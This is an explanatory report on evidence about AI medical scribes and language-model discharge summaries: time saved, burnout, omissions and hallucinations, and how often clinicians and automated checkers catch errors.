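Many hospitals compare their clinicians before and after they start using a scribe, which can overstate how much time the scribe saves. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors using Nabla in the UCLA trial went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. But the control group, which had no scribe, also became 18 seconds faster, so the trial supports attributing only 23 of the 41 seconds to Nabla.

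Two surveys found less burnout after clinicians started using AI scribes, but they also lacked control groups. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Reynolds reports a larger drop, of 22 percentage points, in a survey at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system.

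The clinicians in the 30-day study were volunteers. People who sign up for help with their notes may be going through an unusually bad period, and some would have recovered without a scribe. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials also relied on willing participants, but compared them with equally willing clinicians. Their results may still not apply to clinicians who don't want a scribe.

A new tool may also improve people's mood for a few weeks. But Afshar and Baumann found little sign that the effect on well-being changed during their trial, so novelty may not matter much over 24 weeks.

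Another explanation is that clinicians do the work later. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 99 clinicians in which DAX saved about 46 seconds of documentation per patient, but time spent in the record after hours increased significantly. If a doctor corrects her drafts at home, the delay can look like a saving in a study that measures only part of her day.

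Some hospitals also leave clinicians who gave up on the scribe out of their results. *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), from the American Hospital Association (AHA), reports that Intermountain Health cut time in notes by 27% per appointment, but this figure covers only clinicians who used the scribe at least ten times.

Trials can understate how much time AI scribes save when doctors use them, because they also count doctors who hardly used the tool. If Nabla had no effect on visits where doctors didn't use it, the average saving of 23 seconds across all visits would mean an average of 78 seconds saved on visits where they did.

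Clinicians' own estimates don't show whether scribes save time either. In a study of 252 doctors, also described in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap*, 86.5% believed that a scribe had reduced their documentation time. According to the logs, these doctors were no more likely than the others to have saved time.

### What clinicians do with the time

There is little clear evidence that the time saved gives clinicians freer evenings. In the JAMA study, work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes per 8 hours of patient appointments, which could be due to chance. The Wisconsin trial initially found a fall of half an hour a day, but when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations, the estimate dropped to 0.19 hours (11 minutes) and was no longer statistically significant. Jefferson Health, in Philadelphia, had a better result. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI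 cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that clinicians' evening work there fell by up to 16.6%, though this is the best figure, not the typical one.

Clinicians with scribes see slightly more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues found 0.49 extra visits a week. Average visits fell in both groups after the scribes arrived, but they fell less among clinicians who received one. None of the five systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe.

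Such a small increase casts doubt on some forecasts. EMJ's *AI-Scribe Shows Major NHS Benefits* describes a British trial whose economic model valued the extra capacity at up to £658 million a year across the NHS. The model assumes that each clinician can see one more patient per shift with a scribe. For someone who works five shifts a week, that is ten times the increase in the JAMA study.

MGRI Blog's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* summarises a study of more than 198,000 emergency visits. AI scribes saved doctors 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes saved 3.3 minutes, but neither increased the number of patients seen per hour, even though emergency departments usually have another patient waiting.

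### What patients notice

AI scribes may help patients more by letting doctors pay attention to them than by speeding up consultations. In a Singapore study, clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation with a scribe and 69.6% without one, but consultations were no shorter. Of 39 patients surveyed, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, and none felt uncomfortable with the technology.

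In Wisconsin, researchers interviewed 20 patients, who described their clinicians as more attentive and their explanations as clearer. However, the team had invited 856 patients, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Few patients refuse to be recorded. Only 22 refused in the Wisconsin trial and fewer than 10% in the UCLA trial, and 92% consented in the British trial. These figures show that patients tolerate scribes, but they don't measure whether care improves.

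### Who benefits most

The averages conceal large differences. These are the reductions in documentation time in the JAMA study, per 8 hours of scheduled patients:

| Group | Minutes saved |
|---|---|
| Primary care | 26.9 |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 |
| Women | 19.9 |
| Men | 10.8 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 |
| Senior doctors | 13.3 |
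| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 |

Resident doctors with a scribe saved 94.4 minutes, but there were only 37 of them. Residents also need to learn to write notes, and nobody yet knows how a scribe affects that learning.

Only about a third of the clinicians with a scribe used it in at least half of their visits. In one emergency department in the *Ambient Documentation Systems* review, the top 10% of users accounted for 70.5% of scribe-recorded visits. Using the tool more would not necessarily save everyone 27 minutes, because people presumably use a scribe often when it suits their work, and those who abandon it may have good reasons. Doctors in that emergency department also tended to use the scribe for less serious cases and visits without an interpreter, where notes are probably quicker to write anyway.

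Clinicians' comments vary just as much. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one doctor who already worked efficiently reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another called the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

### Is less burnout a good enough reason to buy one?

In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, says the time savings are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout seen in earlier research. The UCLA trial supports her view, since DAX saved no measurable time, yet its users' exhaustion scores improved at least as much as those of Nabla's users.

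One explanation is that a scribe's main benefit is to make the work less tiring, even when it takes as long. A doctor who doesn't have to memorise details or type while listening may finish the day with more energy. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, ten clinicians described less stress and more focus on the patient, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the scribe.

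Burnout scores may be biased, because clinicians know whether they have a scribe and those who want to keep it have a reason to report feeling better. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a preprint by Chin and colleagues that supports this concern. In their randomised trial of software that summarises patients' charts, exhaustion fell by 0.24 points, about as much as with Nabla, yet the software saved 1.2 seconds per patient and clinicians ignored most of its summaries. Some of the improvement may therefore come from receiving help of any kind.

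The benefit may also vary from place to place. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, combined results on scribes and burnout and found that the range of effects to expect in a new setting included no benefit. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, argues that AI tends to replace writing with checking, and may pass some work from doctors to nurses and assistants. Studies that survey only the scribe's users would miss the work passed to other staff.

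People also disagree about what hospitals should do with the time saved. In a JAMA editorial quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, researchers from the health organisation Kaiser Permanente warn against using it simply to fit in more visits. They would rather judge scribes by patients' health, and point out that keeping experienced staff also saves money. The trials lasted only two to six months, so they can't show whether fewer clinicians resign.

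The case for AI scribes is strongest where they replace a more expensive service. The University of Wisconsin's health system has cut the number of clinicians using its older virtual scribe service from 250 to 35, which lowered costs by $4.4 million. A hospital with no such service to replace is mostly paying for a probable reduction in clinicians' exhaustion. It could limit the expense by giving scribes to volunteers first and withdrawing licences from clinicians who rarely use them.

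## Can a model safely summarise a hospital stay or a patient's record?

Language models can write discharge summaries that doctors rate about as highly as their colleagues' work, but in two of the three main comparisons the models left out more. The evidence supports using them only for first drafts that a doctor checks against the record before sending them out.

### How the software builds a summary

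*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Epic that writes discharge summaries from the patient's main problem, the problem list, coded events and certain types of note, taken in date order. It doesn't receive test results or scans separately, so it can include a result only if someone mentioned it in a note.

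The notes then have to fit within the amount of text the model can read at once, which is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built for a London hospital trust with a version of GPT-4 that could handle 128,000 tokens. They left out some nursing notes and ward-meeting records that junior doctors considered less useful. If a patient's notes were still too long, the researchers split them into five overlapping parts, told the model to delete repetition without changing the wording, and joined the results. Other systems search the record and give the model only the passages that seem relevant. With both methods, a fact that the software filters out can't reach the summary.

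Some systems write the summary in one step, while others build it in stages. *VeriFact* (2025) prompts a model to draft an account of the stay from part of the record, then rewrite it to include each new piece of information. MedAgentBrief, from Stanford University, starts with the patient's history, the physical examination and the latest note. It refines the draft with the other notes in date order, checks for hallucinations and links each statement to its source note. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) tested it on 30 patients who had spent 2 to 14 days in hospital. With every model tested, its summaries contained more of the key facts than summaries from a single prompt, but they cost more to produce.

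The links let a doctor click on a statement and read the source note. They make it quicker to check what the summary includes, but they don't reveal omissions.

### Why summarising is harder than transcribing

O'Kane and colleagues point out that deciding what a record can safely omit requires judgement that transcription does not. An AI scribe makes such decisions about one conversation, whereas a hospital stay produces hundreds of sentences by many people, some of which go out of date within hours. Doctors may record suspected pneumonia on Monday and rule it out on Wednesday, so a model that gives both notes equal weight could report a disease the patient never had.

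The model also repeats mistakes in the record. Clinicians often copy an earlier note and update it, which makes records longer and spreads old errors. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found notes had grown 60% longer in a decade. If an AI scribe once recorded her daughter's history of blood clots as Joan Pruitt's own, the hospital's admission note and every daily note after it might repeat the error. The model would then find the same false statement in six places and nothing to contradict it, so its summary would match the record but be wrong about Joan.

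### How a fluent summary can hide a dangerous omission

Joan takes a blood thinner because she has an irregular heartbeat, which can cause clots and strokes. Her surgeons stop the drug before her back operation to reduce the risk of bleeding around the spine. Two days after the operation, one of them writes, "Restart blood thinner on 14 May if wound dry." Later notes say only that the drug is on hold. The model drafts this summary:

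"Ms Pruitt, 70, came in for planned surgery on a slipped disc. The operation went well and her leg pain improved. She was walking with a frame by the second day and went home with paracetamol and a short course of oxycodone. The surgical team will see her in six weeks."

Every statement in the summary is true, and a program could link each one to a note. The account seems complete from admission to follow-up. Joan's family doctor might not notice that it never mentions the blood thinner, or might assume that the surgeons had stopped it for good. Joan could then spend six weeks or more without protection against a stroke.

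If a summary leaves out which medicines were stopped and when to restart them, a form with a box for that information would make the omission easier to see, because the box would be empty. A hospital could therefore use the model only to describe what happened during the stay, and require a doctor to record a decision about every drug the patient took before admission.

### Blinded comparisons with doctors

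*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries written by doctors with summaries written by GPT-4 Turbo for 100 patients who had spent three to six days in hospital at UCSF. The 22 reviewers didn't know which summaries the model had written. Two hospital doctors checked each summary against the patient's notes.

| Average per summary | Model | Doctor |
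|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference in errors, while the difference in hallucinations could be due to chance. Some of the doctors' apparent hallucinations may have been true but missing from the notes. The reviewers had no clear preference overall. They found the model's summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive.

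The model's individual errors were about as harmful as the doctors', so its higher overall harm score probably reflects its larger number of errors. Both averages are below 1, the score for emotional distress or inconvenience. But one of the model's summaries, and none of the doctors', scored at least 4, meaning it could cause permanent harm. Reviewers also gave 11 individual errors a score of 4 or more, six by the model and five by doctors. Ten of the 11 were omissions. The study excluded patients whose notes were too long for an earlier version of GPT-4, so its results may not apply to complicated stays.

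An Imperial College London study of 1,294 hospital stays found a much better result for the model. Twelve doctors reviewed summaries without knowing their source. They approved 92% of GPT-4o mini's summaries with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of clinicians' summaries. They also rated the model's summaries as more complete and accurate.

*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the model's summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm in the section describing the stay, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. In the section on plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

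According to Imperial's web page, the study appeared in JMIR AI, but the page links to the prototype test by Carenzo and colleagues, which covered only 52 stays. The final test included nine of these, and the reviewers were willing to sign eight of the nine summaries, five of them after minor changes. Yesil says the larger study appeared in JAMA Network Open in November 2026.

The London result may reflect the quality of the clinicians' summaries as much as the model's. About half of the clinicians' plans scored 3 or higher for potential harm, which suggests a weak standard for comparison. Clinicians also helped design the model's prompt, so its summaries may have matched what the reviewers considered good. Each stay had only one summary, by either the model or a clinician, so the reviewers compared summaries of different patients. The typical patient was 46 and stayed three days.

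A doctor's approval doesn't mean that a summary was safe as written. If doctors approved 92% of the model's summaries and 26.2% had a harm score of at least 3, then at least 18% of all its summaries were both approved and given a harm score that high. A minor change, such as adding the date to restart a blood thinner, may remove the danger, but only if the doctor notices the omission.

Mehri and colleagues came closer to normal practice by testing Epic's tool inside the record system of a Dutch teaching hospital in Groningen. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025, each pair containing one by the model, GPT-4o, and one by a doctor. Two clinicians reviewed each pair. The model scored slightly lower for completeness and slightly higher for conciseness, and the total scores were the same. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries for routine use, compared with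 95.5% of the doctors'. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the doctors'.

Length may explain some of the omissions. The model's summaries ranged from 68 to 176 words, while the doctors' ranged from 40 to 966. A model that writes about as much for a simple stay as for a complicated one will probably leave out more of the complicated one. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these lacked part of the clinical course, and nine lacked part of the management plan.

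The reviewers reported no hallucinations, but they couldn't see the patients' records. They could spot an implausible statement or a fact that appeared in only one of the two summaries, but not a plausible invention or a fact missing from both. The study therefore shows how the summaries look to a family doctor who receives them, but is weak evidence that they were accurate.

### The Stanford pilot

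Stanford tested MedAgentBrief on patients who were still in hospital. From August to October 2025, the system wrote a new draft every night for each patient on a 24-bed unit and emailed it to the responsible doctor. The 11 doctors could use, edit or ignore the drafts. Of 384 discharge summaries, 219 (57%) included some text from the drafts.

The doctors commented on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They rated 88 of the drafts as having no potential for harm before editing, 11 as having potential for mild harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm.

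Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the most serious case. The draft recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the nine-day course of treatment was complete and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of another condition. Another clinician might have thought the infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

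Many omissions had simple causes. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), some events happened after the system had written the overnight draft, and some laboratory results were stored outside the notes. Writing the draft later and including more records might solve these problems, but a better model wouldn't. In other cases the model didn't identify a detail as important. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that drafts also left out competing diagnoses or made a diagnosis seem more certain than it was.

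These ratings are more informative than those from Groningen because the doctors were treating the patients. But the doctors chose which drafts to comment on, and they had used 88 of the 100. Even in a random sample of 100, finding no severe harm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The doctors' average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although scores rose for two of the ten doctors who completed both surveys. The pilot had no control group. Median time per summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, which could be due to chance.

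April Liang, a Stanford doctor who helped run the study, found the drafts most useful for complex patients she met shortly before they went home. One draft mentioned a patient's anaemia, which wasn't central to the stay but mattered to the family doctor. However, doctors who meet a patient that late are also the least able to notice from memory what a draft omits.

Stanford kept using the system for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 in favour of a similar tool from its records supplier. The pilot's safety results don't automatically apply to the new tool, which may use a different model, prompt and set of notes.

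### The NHS pilot and its critics

Chelsea and Westminster, an NHS trust in London, has used a language model to draft discharge summaries since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The tool runs on the Federated Data Platform, a national system for NHS data, and NHS England plans to offer it more widely. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports that it was also live at another trust, Central and North West London, by April 2026.

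The tool links its drafts to the clinical notes, and a clinician must review and finalise each draft before it goes to the patient and family doctor. When NHS England demonstrated the tool to an advisory group in September 2025, members warned that it could lose clinically relevant information. The minutes, NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025), record that one family doctor was particularly worried about its classification as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category. The software makes no diagnosis, but it can still affect treatment if a summary is wrong.

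Victoria Tzortziou Brown, who chairs the Royal College of General Practitioners, wants an independent evaluation showing that the tool is at least as safe as current practice before the NHS uses it more widely. She says the evaluation should include tests in busy hospitals and that the NHS should publish the results in full. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, is also concerned about the speed of the rollout, despite assurances that a person will sign off every summary. NHS England replied to the advisory group that the tool supports clinical judgement and has several validation steps to avoid losing information.

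Accounts of the tool's status are hard to reconcile. According to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), officials told the advisory group in April 2026 that they couldn't finalise the data protection assessment until the tool reached "pilot stage". By then the trust had reportedly been using it for eight months. NHS England has since described work with the medical devices regulator on a language model tool in the AI Airlock, a programme for testing how to regulate new AI devices (Templeman-Coleman, 2026, *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*). The independent evaluation that Tzortziou Brown asked for doesn't seem to have appeared.

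The Imperial study can't fill this gap because it tested a different tool, and its reviewers judged summaries of past stays without the time pressure of a ward.

### Summaries of long records

Doctors also use models to catch up on a patient's history before a visit. Kahl and colleagues asked ten emergency and primary care doctors in San Diego to test an Epic tool for this in August and September 2024. The doctors commented on 147 summaries. They made 71 positive comments, but mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other false information 5 times. One false statement described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the specialist had called it severe, which could make treatment seem less urgent.

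The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own answer, and one doctor complained that this restricted a summary to two notes. Newer models can read far more, so this cause of omissions should become less common. But doctors also reported that summaries left out facts that were in the notes the model had received. The tool used the same prompt for every doctor, although an emergency doctor and a family doctor need different things from a record.

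In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. The model's summary had a higher average rating than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. Reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in the model's summaries and 12 in the clinicians', so the model's lower ratings don't seem to be due to more false statements. In the one error that a reviewer called a hallucination, the model's summary gave worsening disease as the reason a doctor had increased the dose of a diabetes drug. The doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose.

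Some published error rates partly reflect how researchers prepare records. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* used notes with identifying details blacked out. In 15 cases, GPT-4 filled in blacked-out text, for instance with the word "headache". A hospital's own records wouldn't have those gaps. Other errors in the study, such as reporting a negative examination for the cause of dizziness as positive, could also happen with complete records.

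### What automatic checks can find

No hospital can have two doctors check every summary against the full record, so researchers are trying to automate the checking. Older scoring methods count the words that a summary shares with one written by a doctor, so a single wrong word that changes the meaning barely affects the score, as with word error rate. Mehri and colleagues cite several studies in which such scores agreed poorly with experts' judgements.

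Newer methods use language models to compare meaning. VeriFact looks for evidence of each fact in a summary, as Nabla's check on its scribe does, but it searches the patient's whole record. *MedFactEval* instead starts with a list of facts that doctors consider essential for the patient, and several models vote on whether the summary includes each one. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that these votes can reliably reproduce doctors' judgements, but doctors still have to write the lists.

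Automatic grading can also monitor the quality of discharge summaries across a whole hospital. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (2026) trained models on 1,876 summaries that clinicians had graded, then applied them to 107,000. The models scored 87% to 95% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. That is accurate enough to reveal trends, but the models would misjudge many individual summaries.

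Without a doctor's list of important facts, software that looks for omissions has to estimate importance itself. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to score every sentence in the source for its importance and for whether the summary covers it, then flags sentences that seem important and missing. The researchers set the cut-offs so that it should miss at most 15% of omissions on average.

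On one hospital's discharge summaries, CARE found 91% of the omissions, but it had to flag about 236 of the 359 sentences in the average record. A doctor who has to read two-thirds of the record saves little time. CARE flagged so many partly because the model that supplied the "correct" answers classed 61% of the sentences as important omissions, more than a summary a tenth as long as the record could include. CARE was far more selective about hallucinations, flagging 23% of the summary's sentences and finding 95% of the unsupported ones.

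Even imperfect flags can help clinicians find omissions. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of omissions working alone. With CARE, they found 60.3% themselves, and the flags raised the total covered to 79.0% without making the reviews longer.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, tried to make the flags more selective. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes doctors would include in their summaries. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and a language model checks whether the draft covers them. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

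Two clinicians reviewed the software's ten strongest warnings for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of the warnings as meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only half of those. Both clinicians agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. These figures may be too high, because the clinicians saw an AI-written explanation with each warning, and the review included no planted false warnings to test whether they agreed too readily. They also didn't search the full records, so nobody knows how many omissions the software missed.

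Software that learns from past summaries can also learn to repeat their omissions. If doctors at a hospital often forget to mention when to restart a blood thinner, the software may leave out that instruction too.

Three possible errors in Joan's summary show how the methods differ:

| Type of check | Invented reflex test | Missing restart date | False history of clots copied through the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
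| Compare each statement with the record | Should find it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Look for facts on a doctor's list | Misses it | Finds it if the date is on the list | Misses it |
| Look for important sentences that the summary omits | Misses it | Finds it if the software ranks the sentence highly | Misses it |

A hospital could combine the checks to cover both invented and missing facts. To correct the false history of clots, a clinician would need to ask Joan or find a record from before the mistake.

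## Does human review catch the errors?

In the experiments described below, clinicians on average missed roughly 40% to 75% of the errors. None of those experiments tested insurance reviewers. Companies that sell scribes reassure people about errors by saying that a clinician signs every note. Insurers that automate reviews similarly say that a clinician reviews every denial on medical grounds.

### What a reviewer needs

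A reviewer needs time to compare the draft with its source, access to that source, the authority to change the result, and no penalty for doing so. Joan's doctor usually has all of these except time, because her next patient may already be waiting. She was in the room with Joan and can rewrite any sentence without penalty. A doctor who reviews Joan's scan request for an insurer can overrule the software, but has never met Joan and sees only what the clinic sent.

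Even a reviewer with all four can fall into automation bias. Doctors have to recall the visit and decide what matters when they write a note, but they can accept a fluent draft without doing either. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that trainees are most at risk because they are still learning to judge what belongs in a note. They also point out that research on scribes has concentrated on time and workload, and has not measured whether clinicians catch errors in the notes they sign.

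In the Stanford pilot of discharge summaries, doctors believed that each draft saved them more than 10 minutes, but time logs showed a saving of three minutes at best. According to Stanford (2026), the likely reason is that correcting a draft felt easier than writing from scratch. That is good for tired doctors, but they may also check the text less closely without noticing.

### The NYU Langone study

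Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied how doctors edit drafts at NYU Langone Health in New York. They chose 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. For each stay, they had one summary written by the patient's own clinicians and another generated by a tool in Epic's record system using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

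Ten resident doctors edited the accounts to make them complete, concise, cohesive and free of false content. They had 10 minutes to read the patient's record and 3 minutes to edit each account, and they did not know which one the AI had written.

| Average per account | AI draft | Clinicians' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |
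| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning, on an automated measure | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, again without knowing who had written the originals. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 ratings. They found the AI versions more complete and the overall quality about equal. But they considered the AI version less accurate in 52 ratings (26%) and the clinicians' version less accurate in 19 (9.5%), and saw no difference in accuracy in the other 129. In 43 of the 52 ratings against the AI version, they considered the clinicians' version only slightly better.

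The residents therefore changed less of the AI text and left more errors in it. In *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review), William Small warns that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. His study can't show that this caused the extra errors, because the residents didn't know which drafts came from AI. The AI drafts were also a quarter longer, so the residents had to check about 94 words a minute instead of 75. Nobody rated the drafts before editing, so the residents may have removed most of the AI's errors or very few.

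Some of the errors arose because the models could not read a long record at once, as newer models can. The tool instead worked from summaries of summaries, which often muddled the order of events.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained an error.

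According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Other studies of checking have found higher rates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) includes several of them. The last row of this table comes from the study of notes dictated in 2016, in which doctors made the final check after a transcriptionist.

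| What clinicians checked | Errors they caught |
|---|---|
| AI replies to patients, with planted errors | About 25% to 35% |
| Summaries with the source alongside (omissions only) | 50.4% |
| Radiology reports with missing words | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |
| Dictated notes before signing (clinically significant errors) | About 49% (20 of 41) |

The tasks differ too much for an average to mean anything. A missing word in a radiology report often leaves a sentence that no longer makes sense, so it should be easier to spot than a missing symptom. In practice, a doctor usually checks a scribe's draft of a visit she has just conducted. Her memory of the visit should help her, but none of these studies tested this kind of review.

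### What clinicians change, and how long they take

Hospitals can count edits much more easily than errors. Taylor reports that in the pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors changed 9.0% or less of the words in half of the drafts and left 14.9% of 960 drafts untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual doctors. A doctor who changes 1.9% of the words may have a scribe that suits her way of speaking, or she may barely read the drafts.

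*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found large differences in how much clinicians edited. It classed 84.5% as moderate editors and 13.5% as heavy editors, who probably reorganised whole sections.

When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they often change medical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits to 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. However, the researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited and didn't check whether the final versions were correct.

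*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), by the same team, reports interviews with 30 clinicians about why they edited drafts. Some had removed facts about someone other than the patient, such as a spouse's transplant. Others had restored doubt that the draft had dropped, for example where the doctor said "possibly" and the scribe recorded a definite diagnosis. A neurosurgeon described making sure that notes recorded the weeks of physiotherapy that insurers require before an operation, the same kind of detail missing from Joan's note.

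*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and found that when clinicians replaced wording, they added cautious language more often than they removed it.

Less is known about how long the checking takes. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would come to 72 minutes a day for a doctor with 16 patients. Doctors in the Nabla group at UCLA spent 3 minutes 49 seconds on each note in total. The two studies measured time differently, but the comparison suggests that a thorough check could use up much of the time a scribe saves.

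Reading a draft is much quicker than checking it. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading all 248 AI notes would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each, which includes no time to compare the notes with anything else.

Clinicians' own accounts also suggest that review habits vary. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who use scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% correct nearly all of their drafts, 16% correct a tenth or fewer.

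### Why a better model may not mean fewer faulty notes

The number of faulty notes that reach the record depends on both the software and the reviewer:

faulty notes filed = faulty drafts × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a hospital's scribe makes an error in 30 of every 100 drafts and the doctors catch two-thirds of them. The hospital then buys a better scribe, which makes an error in only 15. The doctors come across fewer mistakes, start to trust the drafts and catch only a third, so 10 of every 100 drafts still contain an error after review, the same as before.

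| | Faulty drafts per 100 | Share caught | Faulty notes filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scribe | 30 | Two-thirds | 10 |
| New scribe, less careful checking | 15 | One-third | 10 |
| New scribe, same checking | 15 | Two-thirds | 5 |

The doctors could catch a smaller share of errors even if they stayed just as careful. If the new scribe no longer makes obvious mistakes, such as garbled drug names, the errors that remain will be harder to spot. None of the studies above followed the same doctors as their software improved, so they can't show how large this effect is.

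The two-month Davis pilot produced an estimated 400 or so seriously faulty drafts. Doctors would have filed about 280 of them if they caught 30%, as in the experiment with patients' messages, and about 130 if they caught two-thirds. The harm can also grow after the doctor signs because, as Klang (2026) argues, other clinicians and AI tools copy, summarise and code the note.

### Are omissions harder to catch?

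Joan's doctor can question an invented reflex test because it appears in the text, but to notice that the physiotherapy is missing, she has to remember the conversation. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason.

The evidence on how well human reviewers catch errors is not clear-cut. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The emergency department study also suggests that clinicians notice gaps, because they added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted a median of zero. But some of the additions may have been things nobody said aloud, and the few deletions could mean either that the drafts contained little false content or that clinicians seldom challenged it.

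A doctor who was in the room may therefore find omissions more easily than the argument implies. People who weren't there, such as the family doctor who receives a discharge summary or the insurer's reviewer, have no memory of the visit to compare with the note, and neither does software that is given only the note.

### Remedies

After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note and planned a randomised trial of the tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Like the links in Stanford's drafts, these links don't show what a summary leaves out.

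Software can flag gaps, as CARE did in its preliminary test. Software could also mark uncertain statements in a draft, and Guo and colleagues recommend that developers make cautious wording the default.

A second model can check every draft, however busy the clinic is. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a GPT-5.4 checker on 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair had a single error and the other did not. They measured how often each version gave the faulty note a lower score, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The checkers did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

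Changing the wording of the instructions or asking the model several times made little difference. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the correct notes, and cost about 5 cents per note. The method usually failed when the missing fact was fully restated elsewhere in the note.

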